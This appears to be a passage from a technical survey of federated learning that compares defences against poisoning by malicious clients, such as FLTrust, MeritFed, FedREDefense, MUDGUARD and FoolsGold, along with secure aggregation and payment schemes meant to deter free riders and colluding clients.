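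Molodtsov and colleagues attribute FLTrust's failures to a reliance on an honest majority, but FLTrust's formula does not require one, and the method also collapsed under LIE, where only two of the five hospitals were malicious. Its failure under random updates suggests instead that the honest hospitals' updates scored close to zero. A random vector is almost perpendicular to the server's update and should score close to zero, so random updates could dominate only if the honest ones scored close to zero too. Bant tests whether an update helps, which may be an easier test to pass than pointing in nearly the same direction as the server's update.

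Bant takes more computing time than FLTrust. With 100 clients and 500 validation images, the server has to make 50,000 predictions per round. These experiments included no backdoor attacks, which a test on validation images can miss.

### One client's own data

MeritFed, the method of Tupitsa, Horváth and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Can Find Friends That Are Advantageous*, gives up on training one model for everybody. It trains a model for one target client, such as a hospital that wants to learn from others, and judges every update by that client's data. In each round it looks for non-negative weights, adding up to one, that solve

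$$\min_r\ L_1\Big(w+\sum_k r_k\delta_k\Big),$$

where $L_1$ is the target client's loss. AutoBant uses almost the same rule with the server's data in place of the target's.

The target client can keep its data local. The server sends trial models to the target, which returns only their losses, so the target never receives another client's update directly. The method worked about as well when it reused the target's training data as when it had separate validation data.

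Tupitsa and colleagues prove that, if the server finds nearly the best weights, MeritFed converges at least as well as averaging updates from only the clients whose data have the same distribution as the target's. The proof assumes nothing about what the remaining clients send, so the target could be the only honest client.

MeritFed's test of a malicious majority had 55 clients, of whom 50 were malicious. The attackers reversed their updates, added noise, or used LIE or the Empire attack. MeritFed did about as well as averaging only the five honest clients' updates, which would require knowing who those clients were. However, the clients only had to estimate the mean of ten-dimensional data, whereas a neural network may have millions of parameters. The experiments on images and text had no attackers, only clients with more or less suitable data.

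Those experiments do show an advantage over rules that favour updates resembling most of the others. In another estimation task, five clients had the target's distribution, 95 had a slightly different one and 50 had a very different one. When the 95 clients' distribution was close enough to the target's, MeritFed used their updates and beat the average of the five clients that matched the target exactly. It keeps updates that help the target, even from clients with different data.

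The server has to store every client's update while it searches for the weights, and repeat the search for each client that wants a model. Tupitsa and colleagues leave to future work an efficient version that handles all clients at once. LiD-FL also relies on clients' private data, but its clients vote on a shared list of models.

### Evidence of real training

FedREDefense (Xie et al.) checks whether a client's update could have come from training on any data at all. It needs no trusted data and does not compare clients with one another.

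1. The server creates ten artificial examples for the client, starting with random noise.
2. It trains a copy of the current model on them for five steps and compares the resulting change, $\tilde\delta_k$, with the client's update.
3. It adjusts the examples to bring the two closer together, and repeats the process until the match is good enough or it reaches a limit.
4. It calculates the reconstruction error, $e_k=\lVert\tilde\delta_k-\delta_k\rVert^2/\lVert\delta_k\rVert^2$, and permanently expels the client if this is above 0.6.

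The server would get an error of 1 by guessing no change. Honest updates usually had errors between 0 and 0.3, while fabricated ones had errors between 0.7 and 1. Training on real examples can change a model only in certain ways, and ten well-chosen examples can reproduce most of that change, but no such examples exist for a vector that an attacker built from a formula.

This calculation does not involve other clients, so it does not matter how many there are or how much their data differ. Xie and colleagues tested seven attacks, including LIE, Min-Max and two boosted backdoors, with 8, 28, 48 and 72 malicious clients among 100. The server caught every malicious client the first time that client took part, and never expelled an honest one. With 28 malicious clients and very uneven CIFAR-10 data, accuracy was about 61% under every attack for which they report it, compared with 62% without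 an attack.

FedREDefense cannot detect a client that really trains, but on false data. Attackers who flipped every label reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 53%. Those who also enlarged their updates as far as the threshold allowed, by a factor of between one and two, reduced it to 47%. A minority of clients caused this damage, which Xie and colleagues regard as modest. If most clients flipped their labels in the same way, they would all pass the check and the averaged model would mostly learn the wrong labels. In the earlier example of four camps of 25 clients, every camp trains on real pictures, so FedREDefense would keep all 100 clients.

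The search for examples is slow when a client first takes part, and can take up to 1,500 adjustments on CIFAR-10. The server saves each client's examples for the next round, which brought the average down to 2.4 adjustments per client per round.

### A separate model for each group

MUDGUARD groups the clients and trains a separate model for each group, so the server never has to decide which group is honest. For every pair of clients, it computes the cosine similarity of their updates after subtracting the mean, which gives each client a list of its similarities to all the others. DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins points closer than a set distance, then groups clients whose lists are alike. The server averages the updates within each group and sends the result only to that group's members.

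In the four-camp example, MUDGUARD could return four models, and the 25 honest clients would receive the one trained on correct labels. The server doesn't pick a camp, so this is consistent with the proof that no rule can pick the right one. As with LiD-FL's list, anyone who wants a single model still has to choose among those returned.

*MUDGUARD* reports experiments with up to 90 malicious clients out of 100. With 90 malicious clients on MNIST, the honest clients' accuracy was between 94% and 97%, depending on the attack. Ten honest clients training without attackers reached 97%. An edge-case backdoor succeeded 9% of the time, and an attack designed to evade the clustering less than 1%.

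Grouping is hardest at the start of training, when a model trained on flipped labels is still close to an honest one, so attackers and honest clients may share a group for some rounds. An attacker who stays in the honest group is more dangerous here than in FLTrust, because nothing limits the influence of a majority within the group. The tests did not include LIE, Min-Max or Min-Sum, which are designed to keep malicious updates within the spread of honest ones. DBSCAN may also leave honest clients with unusual data outside every group.

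### When likeness counts against a client

FoolsGold is the clearest opposite of truth discovery. The server adds up each client's updates over all the rounds so far to get a total, $H_k$, and bases the client's weight on

$$1-\max_{j\ne k}\cos(H_k,H_j).$$

FoolsGold starts each client's weight at one minus its highest similarity to any other client, then adjusts and rescales the weights to separate the clients more sharply. If 90 fake clients send the same vector every round, each has a similarity of 1 to the others and gets a weight of zero. If ten honest clients have very different data, and none has a similarity above 0.3 to any other client, each starts from at least 0.7. Truth discovery would give the 90 fake clients nearly all the weight. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* tested FoolsGold with up to 99% malicious clients.

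With IID data, however, FoolsGold may penalise honest clients for their likeness, and truth discovery has the better premise.

Attackers who know about FoolsGold can also disguise their likeness. Suppose they want to add a vector $m$ to the model. One sends $m+z$ and a partner sends $m-z$, where $z$ is perpendicular to $m$ and three times as long. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2-\lVert z\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2+\lVert z\rVert^2}=\frac{1-9}{1+9}=-0.8,$$

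but the sum of their updates is $2m$, because the noise cancels. Other pairs can use noise in other perpendicular directions, which gives a similarity of only 0.1 between members of different pairs. FoolsGold would then trust these attackers more than honest clients with a similarity of 0.3. TDFL's clique filter would see them as scattered and could remove them all, provided that the honest clients were similar enough to form a clique.

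ProDiGy combines the two ideas. It rewards closeness, which honest clients have because they are learning the same task, but treats unusual uniformity as a sign of an attack. A group of identical fake clients would fail the uniformity test, and the pairs above would fail the closeness test. Attackers that vary as much as honest clients, such as the camps with wrong labels, can pass both tests.

### Hiding updates from the server

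Clients in federated learning don't share their data, but their updates can reveal it. *MUDGUARD* describes an attack in which a server adjusts dummy examples until they produce a client's update, and recovers images almost pixel for pixel. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates.

In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it from its own. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and 1. A and B agree on 40, B and C on 17, and A and C on 9.

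| Client | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 40 + 9 | 51 |
| B | 5 − 40 + 17 | −18 |
| C | 1 − 17 − 9 | −25 |
| Sum | 2 + 5 + 1 | 8 |

The secret numbers cancel, so the server gets the correct sum, 8. But it can't determine whether C's update was 1 or −1,000, and it can't compute an angle, a distance or a test loss for any one client. Of the defences in this section, only MUDGUARD works in this setting without changes. FedREDefense is especially hard to use with hidden updates because its search for artificial examples closely resembles the privacy attack.

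MUDGUARD avoids the problem by using several servers, more than half of which must be honest. Each client reduces its update to the signs of its entries, writes them as zeros and ones, and splits every bit into random-looking pieces, one for each server. For example, a client could split a 1 among three servers as 0, 1 and 0, which combine to 1 under exclusive-or (1 if an odd number of inputs are 1). The servers can work out where two clients' signs differ without reconstructing either update.

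Using only signs also makes boosting pointless, but it makes the clustering less accurate. Under label flipping on MNIST with 60% malicious clients, MUDGUARD grouped about 93% of clients correctly, compared with 98% for a version with full updates and no privacy protection. Clients also have to add noise before sharing, because if one honest client landed in a group of attackers, the attackers could subtract their own updates from the group's total and recover the honest one. For a large network on CIFAR-10, a round of MUDGUARD took 48 seconds and 5.9 gigabytes of traffic, compared with 24 seconds and 0.76 gigabytes for ordinary federated learning.

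Another system, EIFFeL, lets servers check clients' updates without seeing them, using an existing rule such as FLTrust's. *MUDGUARD* states that EIFFeL can become no better than guessing once half of the clients are malicious. But in the same paper's experiments, EIFFeL stayed accurate beyond that point when it used FLTrust's rule. The number of attackers such a system can withstand depends on the rule it uses.

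The server can run truth discovery with inverse-distance weights using only sums over the clients. It sends out its current estimate, and each client measures the distance from its update to that estimate and calculates a weight. Secure aggregation then adds up the weights and the weighted updates, and the server divides the total of the weighted updates by the total of the weights to get the next estimate. Pillutla and colleagues designed their geometric-median method to work with secure averaging in this way, which is why it needs several exchanges per round. But a malicious client can report any weight, and the server can't check it because the client's update is hidden.

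### The defences compared

The shares in the last column show how far researchers tested each defence. They can't be used to rank the defences by strength, because the tests used different datasets and attacks.

| Defence | Information needed | Assumption about attackers | Largest malicious share tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | About 100 trusted examples on the server | Any number, if the trusted data resemble the clients' | 95% (accurate up to 90%) |
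| Bant | 100 to 500 trusted examples on the server | Any number, if at least one client is honest | 80% |
| MeritFed | The target client's own data | Any number, if the target is honest | 91%, on a ten-dimensional problem |
| LiD-FL | Clients' votes, based on private test data | A known lower bound on the honest share | 80% |
| FedREDefense | Each client's update | They fabricate updates instead of training on false data | 72% |
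| MUDGUARD | All updates, split among several servers | Their updates fall into separate groups from honest ones | 90% |
| FoolsGold | Each client's past updates | They are more alike than honest clients | 99% |
| TDFL, second mode | All updates in a round | They do not form the largest group of similar updates | At least 50% |
| FedTruth | All updates in a round | They make up no more than half of the round's clients | 40% |

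## Why would clients take part honestly?

Filters and low reliability weights limit the harm a bad update can do, but they give a client no reason to spend effort on a good one. Payments can supply a reason. Paying clients by their reliability weights, however, would let colluders who control the estimated truth collect most of the money, and a client that copies an old update could earn more than one that trains. Some better schemes need no validation data but depend on most clients being honest. None of these schemes stops an attacker who gains more from a damaged model than the server pays for a good update.

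### What filtering leaves open

Training uses a client's electricity and computing time, and sometimes requires the client to label data. A client whose update the server removes usually loses only its influence on that round. FedREDefense expels the client permanently, but the attacker can open another account where accounts are free.

Clients can misbehave for different reasons. A malicious client wants to damage the model or plant a backdoor. A self-interested client wants money or a good model while giving up as little as possible, and lies if it benefits from lying. A free rider is a self-interested client that takes the money or the model without training.

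*Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) points out that a client with no data has a motive to invent updates if taking part earns a reward. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) describes the simplest method as sending the model back unchanged. A server can easily spot this, so the paper also studies free riders who disguise it by adding random changes.

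Free riders can do serious damage without meaning to. In *Data-Free Evaluation of User Contributions in Federated Learning*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict clicks on the shopping site Taobao. Its performance fell substantially when a quarter of the clients sent random numbers instead of training. It also fell when clients trained properly but added too much noise to protect their privacy. Such clients may send updates that look just like a noise attack, but unlike saboteurs, they might behave better if the server paid them to.

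### What "individually rational" and "truthful" mean

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what clients send into payments. It is individually rational if a client that follows the rules expects to do at least as well as it would by staying out. If training costs 2, taking part is rational for an honest client that expects to be paid 10, but not for one that expects to be paid 1.

A mechanism is truthful if no client can gain by lying, but researchers use a stronger and a weaker version of this definition. *FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) requires honesty to be a client's best strategy whatever the others do. *Truthful Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning with Crowdsourced Data Labeling* (Zhao, Gong and Mao, 2023) requires only that honesty be best when everyone else is honest, a Nash equilibrium. Honesty is not guaranteed to be best under the weaker version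 once several clients lie together.

### Paying by reliability weight

Suppose ten clients share a pool of 100 each round in proportion to their inverse-distance weights, and training costs each client 5. If all ten are honest and about equally accurate, each receives 10 and keeps 5.

Now suppose that six of the ten clients collude and send the same false update, while the four honest clients agree with one another. After five passes of truth discovery, the colluders together hold 92% of the weight and receive 92 of the 100. Each honest client receives 2, which doesn't cover its costs, so the scheme is no longer individually rational for them. If the honest clients leave, only colluders remain.

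Attackers can also profit when they are a minority. In the earlier example, three attackers imitated seven honest clients and ended with 41% of the weight, so they would receive 41 of the 100.

A client can copy without accomplices, because the server sends out the new model every round and the client can subtract the previous model from it to get the last combined update. Suppose nine honest updates differ from the right update by independent errors of length 1. A tenth client resends the last combined update, which has an error of only 0.5 because averaging cancelled most of the individual errors. Truth discovery then gives the copier 17.5% of the weight and each honest client 9.2%.

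| Clients | Payment to each honest client | Payment to each other client |
|---|---|---|
| 10 honest | 10 | – |
| 4 honest, 6 colluding | 2.0 | 15.3 |
| 7 honest, 3 imitating | 8.4 | 13.7 |
| 9 honest, 1 copying | 9.2 | 17.5 |
| 10 copying | – | 10 |

The copier earns almost twice as much as an honest client without doing any training. If everyone copied, all ten clients would agree perfectly and share the pool, while the server kept applying the same old update.

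Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, similarly object that paying clients for resembling the combined model, as some existing schemes do, gives them a motive to manipulate that model for their own reward.

### MODEL's incentive mechanism

MODEL, the truth-discovery system with a clustering filter, also includes payments. Wu and colleagues describe its incentive mechanism as truthful, fair and inspired by game theory. They intend it to encourage clients to take part actively and to make malicious clients less inclined to attack.

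The payment mechanism may well make honesty the most profitable choice for a client when the others are honest, but it cannot guarantee this against a colluding majority if payments depend only on the updates. Suppose that six of ten clients train properly but on labels that they have all changed in the same way. The server cannot tell which group is honest, so it must make the same payments whether the six are honest or lying. If it pays the six more than the other four when the six are honest, it also does so when they are lying, and each of the four honest clients could then earn more by switching to the false labels. To keep honesty profitable, the server would need information that the colluders cannot supply, such as a test on trusted data.

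### Paying clients for predicting one another

Peer prediction pays a client when its report helps to predict another client's report. Witt and colleagues' version, KFCA, works on the signs of the updates:

1. The server reduces each update to a plus or a minus for each parameter.
2. It pairs the client with a random peer, picks a parameter, and pays 1 if their signs match there.
3. It picks a different parameter for each of the two clients and deducts 1 if those two unrelated signs match.
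4. It averages the result over many parameters and peers.

The deduction removes the reward for agreeing without effort. A client that sends a plus for every parameter will often match its peers, but it will match them just as often on unrelated parameters, so it earns nothing on average.

Suppose that an honest client gets 70% of the signs right and that pluses and minuses are equally common. Two honest clients match on $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of parameters, compared with 50% on unrelated ones, so each earns 0.08 per parameter. A client that flips all its signs earns −0.08. If a share $\lambda$ of the peers flip their signs, an honest client earns

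$$0.08\,(1-2\lambda).$$

This is 0.032 when 30% flip, zero when half do, and −0.016 when 60% do. Witt and colleagues prove that honest clients earn the highest reward as long as fewer than half of the clients deviate. They acknowledge that above one half the false reports become the standard by which reports are judged, and that every peer-prediction scheme without outside information has this limit.

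An earlier peer-prediction scheme by Lv and colleagues rewards any statistical relationship between two clients' updates. Flipping every sign in an update preserves that relationship, and in Witt and colleagues' experiment, a client that did this still received the full reward under the earlier scheme. KFCA gave that client a smaller reward than it gave the honest clients.

Witt and colleagues also tested KFCA on fine-tuning four language models, for general text, finance, medicine and code. Honest clients earned about 0.21 to 0.45, clients that sent zeros or random numbers earned about nothing, and clients that flipped their signs earned about −0.37 to −0.46. Very uneven data reduced the difference. On MNIST with severely skewed labels, honest clients earned only 0.039. If two clients had no classes in common, neither could predict the other and the payment would fall to zero.

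The scheme's proof assumes that a client that doesn't train knows nothing about the right answer, but every client can work out the last combined update. If that update has 80% of the current signs right, a client earns 0.12 per parameter by copying it, compared with 0.08 by training. Witt and colleagues found that clients that resubmitted their own old updates earned less than honest ones, but did not test clients that submit the last combined update.

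The other gap is that KFCA scores only the signs of updates, while the server averages their full values. A client could multiply its update by ten and still receive full payment, unless the server also limited the magnitude of updates.

### Charging for exaggeration

An honest client with unusual data may want the shared model to fit those data better. Suppose nine clients send 1 and the tenth would honestly send 2. The average would be 1.1, but the tenth client can raise it to 2 by sending 11.

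A fee can remove this motive. Let $g$ be the client's honest update and $m$ the one it sends. For small steps, the benefit that the client gets from its own influence on the average is roughly $\frac{b}{n}\langle g,m\rangle$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $b$ measures how much the client values a better model. This grows without limit as the client enlarges $m$. If the server charges $C\lVert m\rVert^2$, the client's best choice satisfies

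$$\frac{b}{n}\,g-2Cm=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{b}{2Cn}\,g.$$

With $C=b/2n$, a client does best by sending its honest update, $m=g$, whatever the other clients send. The server can then refund each client the average of the fees the others paid, an amount the client cannot influence. Total refunds equal total fees, so the scheme needs no budget. It also needs no validation data.

The server has to know $b$, because a client that cares twice as much as the server assumed will send an update twice as long. The fee also gives clients little reason to train. Sending an honest update instead of nothing is worth $b\lVert g\rVert^2/2n$ to the client, which is tiny with many clients.

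Fake accounts defeat the fee more directly. An attacker who splits a large update evenly among 100 accounts moves the average just as far but pays only a hundredth as much in total fees. Each account also collects a refund.

### FACT and free riding

FACT, by Bornstein and colleagues, addresses clients that save money by using too little data. Suppose that a client's loss, including its costs, is

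$$\frac{A}{m+S}+cm,$$

where $m$ is the number of examples it uses, $S$ is the number that the other clients use, $c$ is the cost per example, and $A$ reflects how noisy training is. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best amount of $m=\sqrt{A/c}-S$, or nothing if that is negative.

With $A=100$ and $c=0.01$, a client training alone would use 100 examples and have a loss of 2. If nine others each contribute 100 examples, joining and contributing another 100 lowers its loss to 1.1, but joining and contributing none lowers it to 0.11. When every client reasons this way, the ten together use only 100 examples, as many as one would have used alone.

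FACT charges a penalty that makes the target of 100 examples the client's best choice again. The server calculates this target from the client's reported cost, so the client could cheat by claiming a higher cost. With a reported cost of 0.04, the target falls to 50.

To discourage such lies, the server runs a competition. Every client pays a fee in advance equal to what it gains from joining. After training, the server randomly sorts the reported costs into groups of three, and the client with the middle cost in each group wins roughly three times the average fee. Losers end up no worse off than if they had trained alone. If a share $F$ of the other costs are below a client's report, its chance of winning is $2F(1-F)$, which is highest, at 50%, when its report is the median.

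Honesty is therefore the best strategy only for a client that believes its true cost is the median. Bornstein and colleagues assume that every client believes this, because clients know nothing about one another's costs. But a small hospital that knows its costs are unusually high has a reason to lie. If 90% of the other clients have lower costs, the hospital wins 18% of the time by reporting its true cost and 50% of the time by reporting the median. The scheme therefore falls short of the paper's own definition of truthfulness, which requires honesty to be the best strategy whatever the other clients do.

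In experiments with 16 clients, FACT reduced the average loss by a factor of up to three on CIFAR-10 and four on MNIST, compared with training alone. When ten simulated hospitals trained a skin-cancer classifier, the loss fell by 66%. Clients earned the most by reporting honestly, but the experiments drew the competing costs from a bell curve centred on each client's true cost, which guarantees that result.

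The penalty also depends on how much data a client really used, which the server can't easily check because it never sees the data. Bornstein and colleagues exclude malicious updates and assume that clients are selfish but share the goal of a good model.

### Paying for updates that pass a test

*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying clients only if their models pass a test. The server tests each client's model on 200 validation examples, pays the client 10 if the loss is below 2.5, and averages only the models that pass. Taking part costs a client 2, so an honest client that passes gains 8 and an attacker that fails loses 2. A client that cares only about payments and costs therefore has no reason to poison its data.

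When half of 100 clients shifted every label by one, the system reached 96.7% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 43.5% for FedAvg and 81.6% for Krum. On Fashion-MNIST, it reached 80.7%, compared with 35.4% for FedAvg and 0.3% for Krum. Honest clients kept 7.56 to 7.79 on average instead of 8, which implies that the server rejected about 2% to 4% of their updates.

These accuracy figures show that the filter works, but they don't show whether the payments encourage clients to be honest. The attackers in the experiments kept attacking regardless of what they earned, so the model would have been just as accurate without payments.

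The payments also don't discourage free riders. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss, the usual measure for such tasks, of $\log 10\approx2.3$, which is below the threshold of 2.5. Later in training, a client can return the server's own model unchanged, pass the test easily and keep the full 10, which is 2 more than a client that trains keeps.

### MURIM's reputation scores

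*MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) combines payments with reputation. The server checks whether a client's response time fits the computing power it claims. It also checks whether the client's contribution is an outlier, which could mean the client added more or less privacy noise than agreed. A client's reliability is the product of its scores on these two checks, built up over many rounds. Payment depends on reliability, speed and contribution, and the server drops clients whose reliability is too low.

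With 100 clients, ten of them lying, MURIM removed every liar and no honest clients when the data was IID. When the data was non-IID, choosing a threshold meant a trade-off between keeping liars and removing honest clients. On MNIST, a threshold of 0.07 left one of the ten liars in on average, while a threshold of 0.10 removed all ten but also about four honest clients. On a set of income records, the strictest threshold removed ten honest clients.

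The poisoning tests are less informative. Reversed and enlarged updates lowered accuracy by 0.87 points under MURIM and 1.29 points under FedAvg, so the attack was too weak to show much about any defence.

MURIM measures contribution by how closely an update's direction matches that of the combined update, so it has the same weakness as payment by reliability weight. Its outlier test uses the range of the middle half of the contributions. If more than three quarters of the clients send the same update, that range shrinks to a single value and every honest client becomes an outlier. A free rider could also pass the timing check by waiting before it replies. Madabushi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet proved that the scheme is truthful or resists collusion.

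### What could be added to truth discovery?

| Scheme | What it rewards | Validation data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability weight | Closeness to the estimated truth | No | Collusion and copying |
| KFCA | Signs that match other clients' signs | No | Half or more of clients deviating together |
| Fee for exaggeration | Updates of honest length | No | Fake accounts |
| FACT | Using enough data and reporting true costs | No | Clients that know others' costs, and malicious updates |
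| Commey and colleagues | Low loss on trusted examples | Yes | Free riding |
| MURIM | Speed, reliability and agreement | No | Collusion |

KFCA fits best with truth discovery because both need only the updates. The server could limit the length of updates, combine them using reliability weights, and set the payments with KFCA. The fee for exaggeration would suit a group of known organisations, where nobody can open 100 accounts. FACT could be added if the server could check how much data each client used, and MURIM's timing check could run alongside any of these schemes.

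None of these combinations would make honesty the more rewarding choice when most clients collude. *Using Truth Detection to Incentivize Workers in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Huang, Yu and colleagues) reaches a similar conclusion about crowdsourcing, where rewards based on comparing workers' answers fail if the workers coordinate. The paper proposes verifying each response independently, even if the check is imperfect. In federated learning, that would mean using a validation set or special hardware that certifies the training. Witt and colleagues warn that such hardware may be impractical on phones.

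Even a perfect check won't deter a client that expects to gain more from attacking than it loses. Under Commey and colleagues' payments, an attacker gives up the 8 it could have earned and loses another 2, so attacking costs it 10 per round. For a competitor who would gain 100,000 from ruining the model, even a one-in-1,000 chance of success is worth 100, so attacking would still be worthwhile. Their calculation leaves out such gains because it counts only payments and costs.

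Deposits could make cheating more expensive. In a blockchain version of KFCA that Witt and colleagues sketch, clients may have to deposit money that they lose if they provably break the rules. This would also make fake accounts expensive. But if a client trains correctly on false labels, the server cannot prove that it broke a rule. If the server instead confiscated the deposits of clients that disagreed with the estimated truth, a colluding majority could cause honest clients to lose theirs.
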